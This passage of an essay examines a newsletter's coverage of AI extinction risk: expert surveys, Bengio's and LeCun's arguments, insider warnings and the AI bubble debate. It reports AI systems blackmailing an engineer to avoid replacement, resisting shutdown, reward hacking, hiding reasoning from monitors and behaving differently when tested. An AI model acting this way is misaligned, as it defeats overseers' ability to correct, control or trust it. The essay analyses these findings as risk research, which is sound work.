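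A much larger survey was available by the time Jestin wrote. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in autumn 2023. Between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so "half" is the top of the range. The median answer was again 5 per cent, except on one question, where it was 10 per cent. Most respondents (68.3 per cent) thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

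AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when it defended its methods in its *FAQ*. A newer poll mainly shows how much the results depend on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent before it began. The mean for a similar question in the 2023 survey was 16.2 per cent.

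### How much weight expert opinion can bear

Jestin's three points form an argument from expert opinion. People who know AI well think it might end humanity, and most readers cannot check the technical reasons themselves, so readers should take the possibility seriously. This argument does not need the long chain of steps in Yudkowsky's, but it depends on whether these experts know something relevant and whether Jestin has picked them fairly.

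Jestin chose researchers by citations, which leaves out Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun has put the risk below 0.01 per cent, less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. If Jestin had chosen by that award instead, his list would have had two researchers who were worried and one who was not.

Suppose a reader takes 15 per cent for Hinton, 20 per cent for Bengio and 0.01 per cent for LeCun, and ignores the differences in what they were estimating. The ordinary average is almost 12 per cent. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, gives more weight to very low estimates and comes to about 1.4 per cent. LeCun's dissent greatly changes how likely catastrophe looks, but it doesn't make the risk negligible unless the reader looks at their reasons and decides that he is right and the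 other two are wrong.

The company heads are open to a different suspicion, because warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Investors could take such warnings as advertising. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out that in 2026 both companies published warnings, released their strongest models yet and filed to go public, all within about two weeks.

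Still, Altman gave his starkest warning before he had an AI company to promote, and Bengio has no chatbot to sell. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives toned it down in public, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Decisions that go against a company's commercial interests are harder to dismiss than statements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August over possible cybersecurity dangers. That shows real concern about the model, though hacking is a much smaller danger than extinction. It makes sense to give the executives' statements little weight on their own and rely more on people with nothing to sell.

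Survey answers also change with how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do all *tasks* better than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The date for all *occupations* was 2116. The FAQ also discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower.

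AI Impacts replies that this effect has appeared only once, and that someone who means one in a million would be more likely to enter 0 or 1 per cent than 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest. This last point is the most persuasive, because a careless overestimate ought to shrink with reflection. However, people who find a danger alarming also tend to think about it more.

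Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 responded, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. But the invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Among respondents who had barely considered the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was still 5 per cent. Activists therefore probably did not produce the result, but it is still a rough guess by people trained to build AI.

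In 2023, the survey's respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as those on the Millennium Prize list. In 2026, an Anthropic mathematician proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with an unreleased version of Claude. That error is a reason to distrust the survey's numbers in general, but it is no reason to expect decades to prepare.

Professional forecasters have been less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI specialists together with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions about politics and economics. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, against 3 per cent for the specialists. Both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and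 the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. It did so in July 2025. A good record on elections may not be much of a guide to a question with no precedents. Even the superforecasters' figure is hard to call negligible, since 0.38 per cent of eight billion people is about 30 million.

### Bengio's loss-of-control argument

Jestin gave some of Bengio's reasons by quoting his April 2025 TED talk just above the three points. Bengio said that companies are building ever smarter AI, and that it is "very plausible" that it will one day be smarter than people. He said it would then have its own agency and goals, which might not match ours, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure it would not turn against us. He compared this to driving blindly into fog.

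Yudkowsky's prediction depends on every step being close to certain. Bengio says only that we could lose control and that no one can rule it out. That claim is much easier to defend, but it leaves open how large the risk is. Someone who thinks each step is only possible might multiply the probabilities and get a tiny risk.

The same newsletter issue supports the claim about ignorance. In it, Amodei admits that when an AI system summarises a document, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another. If engineers cannot explain a system's word choices in a summary, they are badly placed to promise that a far more capable system has safe goals.

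Jestin included Bengio's assurance that "we still have time" but left out his proposed remedy. Bengio wants to separate intelligence from agency by building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, and in June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Companies might still turn such a system into an agent, much as the Alignment Research Center did with GPT-4. Bengio's answer is to use the Scientist AI to block agents' actions that it predicts would cause harm. No one yet knows whether it would predict well enough, but in January 2026 he said this work had made him considerably more optimistic.

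Hinton appears no less worried than before. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years at 20 per cent. Like Yudkowsky, he expected AI systems to seek power and protect themselves to achieve their goals. He wanted international institutes to study how to train benevolent AI.

### Testimony from inside the companies

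In 2026 more of the testimony came from people working on the newest models. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes two unusually high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

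Mills (2026) gives the broadest account in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Training by reward was teaching them to cheat for higher scores, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

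These sources have experience with the systems they are worried about, which Altman lacked in 2015 and Amodei lacked in 2017. They also accuse their own executives of putting profit first, so a publicity campaign is an unlikely explanation. But they are anonymous, "many" is vague, and people who are content with their employer's safety work have less reason to call a journalist. Most of what they describe is trouble controlling current models, and extinction is a further step.

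The companies did not dismiss the worry. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back, even if that hurt its own interests, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If that is right, not releasing a model would protect customers, but the company could still lose control of it.

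## Mid-2025 to 2026: misbehaviour in tests, and the doubts Jestin also reports

In the same late spring 2025 issue as the three-point case, Jestin reported how a new AI model had behaved when its makers tested it. As with the GPT-4 test of 2023, readers could judge the result without deciding which expert to trust.

### The blackmail test

In the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company and had access to emails. Some emails implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and others implied that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions were also to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

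Anthropic reports in its safety report, *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), that Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values. It did so more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. Jestin, who took the item from TechCrunch, gave no figure but reported that Opus 4 attempted blackmail more often than earlier models had.

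He also passed on the caveat that Anthropic had designed the scenario to make blackmail the last resort. According to the system card, the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

Without being told to blackmail anyone, Opus 4 worked out that a secret in one email gave it leverage over a decision in another. It follows from Yudkowsky's argument that a capable system will resist people who try to switch it off, but in early 2023 that prediction rested almost entirely on reasoning. Anthropic later ran similar tests on other companies' models and found that models from every developer resorted to harmful conduct in at least some cases.

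The 84 per cent blackmail rate applies to one contrived situation, and nobody knows how often anything like it arises in practice. If one session in a million resembled it, a service that handles a billion sessions would see about 840 blackmail attempts, though hardly any customers would encounter one.

An attempt is also far from loss of control, since the engineer could accept the embarrassment and switch the model off despite the threat. To stay in place against people's wishes, a model would have to hide its plans, copy itself somewhere safe or make its removal too damaging, and the test measured none of these.

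A year later, in *First synthetic cell, IA déchiffre papyrus carbonisé et déniche footballeurs*, an issue from summer 2026, Jestin reported that Anthropic now thought the blackmail came mainly from training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If so, Opus 4 was imitating the AIs in that text rather than deducing that it had to survive to reach its goals. The blackmail would be just as harmful to the engineer, but the test would support Yudkowsky less than it first seemed to.

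### Why developers depend on tests

Developers would need such tests much less if they could read a model's goals directly. Dario Amodei has admitted that they cannot say why a model chooses one word over another, and this matters for alignment. Engineers can look up every number inside a model, but they do not know which numbers together make up a goal or an intention to deceive, so they have to infer the model's goals from its behaviour.

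Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That is debatable, since doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, relying on its effects in patients. But aspirin works the same way in a clinical trial as outside one, whereas a language model can detect that it is being tested and may behave differently.

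Jestin gave an example of this in *Sora 2 vs Veo 3.1*, the autumn 2025 issue. OpenAI had tried to train its models to stop scheming, or pursuing hidden aims. Its o3 model wrote in its reasoning that its instructions were "likely part of an alignment test". According to the headline Jestin relayed, OpenAI realised that it was teaching the AI to deceive people while covering its tracks. But in the sentence quoted underneath, OpenAI describes that only as a major way such training can fail.

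Jestin also cited Anthropic's finding that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match how it reached its answer, so reading that reasoning is an unreliable way to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour. In *The AI bubble*, an issue from late November 2025, he reported that some models had resisted shutdown in tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies whether people can control AI.

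80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos as the most aligned model to date, with exceptions. It also reports that Mythos recognises when it is being tested and can hide its thoughts. This makes its alignment hard to assess, because a model that recognises tests could score well by pretending to be aligned.

### LeCun against AGI

Jestin also covered the opposing view. *Tout brûler jusqu'à la Manche ?*, an issue from early December 2025, advertises an eight-minute podcast episode on why Yann LeCun thinks AGI is "un concept bidon" (a bogus concept). The episode's title attributes the opinion to LeCun and doesn't show whether Jestin shares it.

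*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun wrote with three other researchers, argues that evolution equipped people for a narrow range of tasks, and that they think their intelligence is general because they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program that beats him is not hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. The paper concludes that a definition of AGI based on human abilities is not general, and that no system could meet a definition covering every possible task, because finite resources spread over endless tasks leave almost nothing for each.

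Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each and handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

LeCun may well be right about the word, but that doesn't reduce the danger. AGI in the ordinary sense requires a machine to match people at most intellectual tasks, not at every conceivable one. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim instead for AI that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks humans can't. That goal is close to superintelligence. The Carlsen example also resembles Yudkowsky's comparison with chess programs.

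LeCun's doubts about today's technology are more relevant. He told an audience at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, that there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through large language models, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He thinks AI needs "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves and use this to plan. Goldfeder and colleagues also repeat his mathematical objection. A language model writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of a correct answer is 37 per cent for 100 pieces and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 pieces.

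Mathematics is a hard test of this because one false step invalidates a proof. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. In July, Claude Fable 5 produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, all within ten days in November.

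The formula is wrong because it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. An AI system can check its work, abandon a bad approach and try again thousands of times. The results also contradict LeCun's claim at VivaTech that language models spread knowledge rather than generate it. He can still point out that software can verify a mathematical proof, while nothing comparable exists for a business plan or a diagnosis. VentureBeat adds that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

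LeCun was unmoved by the Riemann proof, saying that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence), as Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*. Jestin's readers may have doubted this, since the autumn 2025 issue cites a study in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims per mile than human drivers. But Waymo builds its system for driving, and LeCun presumably means that a machine clever enough to prove theorems should be able to learn to drive as a teenager does. That is a fair argument against calling it superintelligence, but a weaker reason for calm, because an AI could blackmail someone without being able to drive.

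Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta and LeCun's boss there until LeCun left, drew the opposite lesson from the same proof. He thought superintelligence was arriving and, in Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026), warned against a "handover of society to AI". LeCun had said weeks earlier that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) reported. At VivaTech he again compared language models to the printing press, as he had in 2023, and said that anyone who blocked them as dangerous was being "a medieval obscurantist". Unlike a printing press, a language model has tried, in a test, to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced.

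### Bubble talk

A second group of doubts is about whether AI is a financial bubble. The late-November issue is headlined "The AI bubble: all you need to know", but Jestin kept the explanation for a special edition for paying subscribers. By early 2026 he also had a podcast episode on whether the bubble would burst, and a paid summary on why there were really three bubbles, each with a "tentative expiration date".

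According to the free December issue, analysts expected big technology companies to spend nearly $3 trillion on AI through 2028 but to generate enough cash for only half of it. JPMorgan Chase estimated that AI would have to bring in about $650 billion a year to justify the investment, about 13 times what it was earning. But the issue also cites an estimate of about 230 per cent growth in generative AI revenue in 2025.

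A crash would affect existential risk mainly through timing. Companies short of money would buy fewer chips and train smaller models. This would amount to the pause that nobody managed to agree on in 2023. It would not make the next powerful model safer, and a company fighting for survival might cut its safety team first. Overinvestment also does not show that a technology is weak. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, but the internet still went on to change most people's working lives.

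Jestin also relayed a charge of self-interest against Amodei. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused him of believing that AI is "so scary that only they should do it". A few weeks later Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Huang said he had admired its work for years. Jestin commented, "Allez comprendre" (go figure). The reversal makes Huang's criticism of Amodei less credible, and perhaps his praise too.

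### "Sont-ils perchés ?"

Jestin was most impatient with Anthropic over the welfare of its models. In November 2025 the company said that it would not fully retire old models, and that it would interview each one about its development and use and record any preferences it expressed. Jestin introduced the news with "Sont-ils perchés ?" (Are they out of their minds?), using the adjective he had applied to Altman's AGI plan in 2023. He asked the question again in early 2026, in *How a professor fought AI with AI*, beside a line from Claude's new constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to think and behave. In that line, Anthropic expresses care for Claude's "psychological security, sense of self, and wellbeing".

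The question is a jab, and the November item contains a good answer to it. Anthropic said that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, but it also gave a safety reason. In tests, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The blackmail scenario put the model in exactly that position. Someone who finds the idea of AI wellbeing absurd could still want to give models a harmless way to object.

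By summer 2026 Jestin was quoting Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies the internal structure of models. Olah said his team kept finding mysterious, even troubling things, including internal states that function like joy, fear and grief. His account suggests that, a year after Amodei's admission, the people best placed to look inside these systems were still surprised by what they found, though it does not establish that a model feels anything.

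### Risk in the 2026 issues

Much of what Jestin published on risk in 2026 went to paying subscribers. Free readers of the early 2026 issue learned that he had summarised a 30-page essay by Amodei on the risks of powerful AI, but not what the essay said. They got two quotations from the constitution, both about Claude's nature and wellbeing and neither about safety. Amodei had argued in the essay that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". By summer Jestin was advertising a summary titled "Anthropic Urges Global Pause in AI Development". Free readers could see that the company's position had apparently changed, but they couldn't find out why from the free edition.

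The free items are short. *Wearable robotic tail; robot fait du ping-pong, du patin à glace*, from spring 2026, reports in one line that Anthropic had warned American officials about Mythos's capacity for large-scale cyberattacks. The summer issue has more, including Hassabis's prediction that AGI could arrive within four years and that society had little time left to prepare.

Robots, defence and space get far more coverage. The spring issue has more than a dozen bullet points on Ukraine and drones, and the free part of the December issue has nothing on loss of control. The three podcast episodes Jestin was promoting in summer 2026 are about a possible Russian attack on Europe, the idea that we live in a simulation, and natural resources.

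When Jestin does sound alarmed in his own asides, it is usually about machines under human control. Writing about a Chinese display of more than 22,000 drones, he asked readers to imagine them with explosives and "good enough AI" to find their targets. After researchers showed that an attacker could take over whole fleets of Unitree's humanoid robots, he wrote "Faudra faire gaffe !" (We'll have to watch out!).
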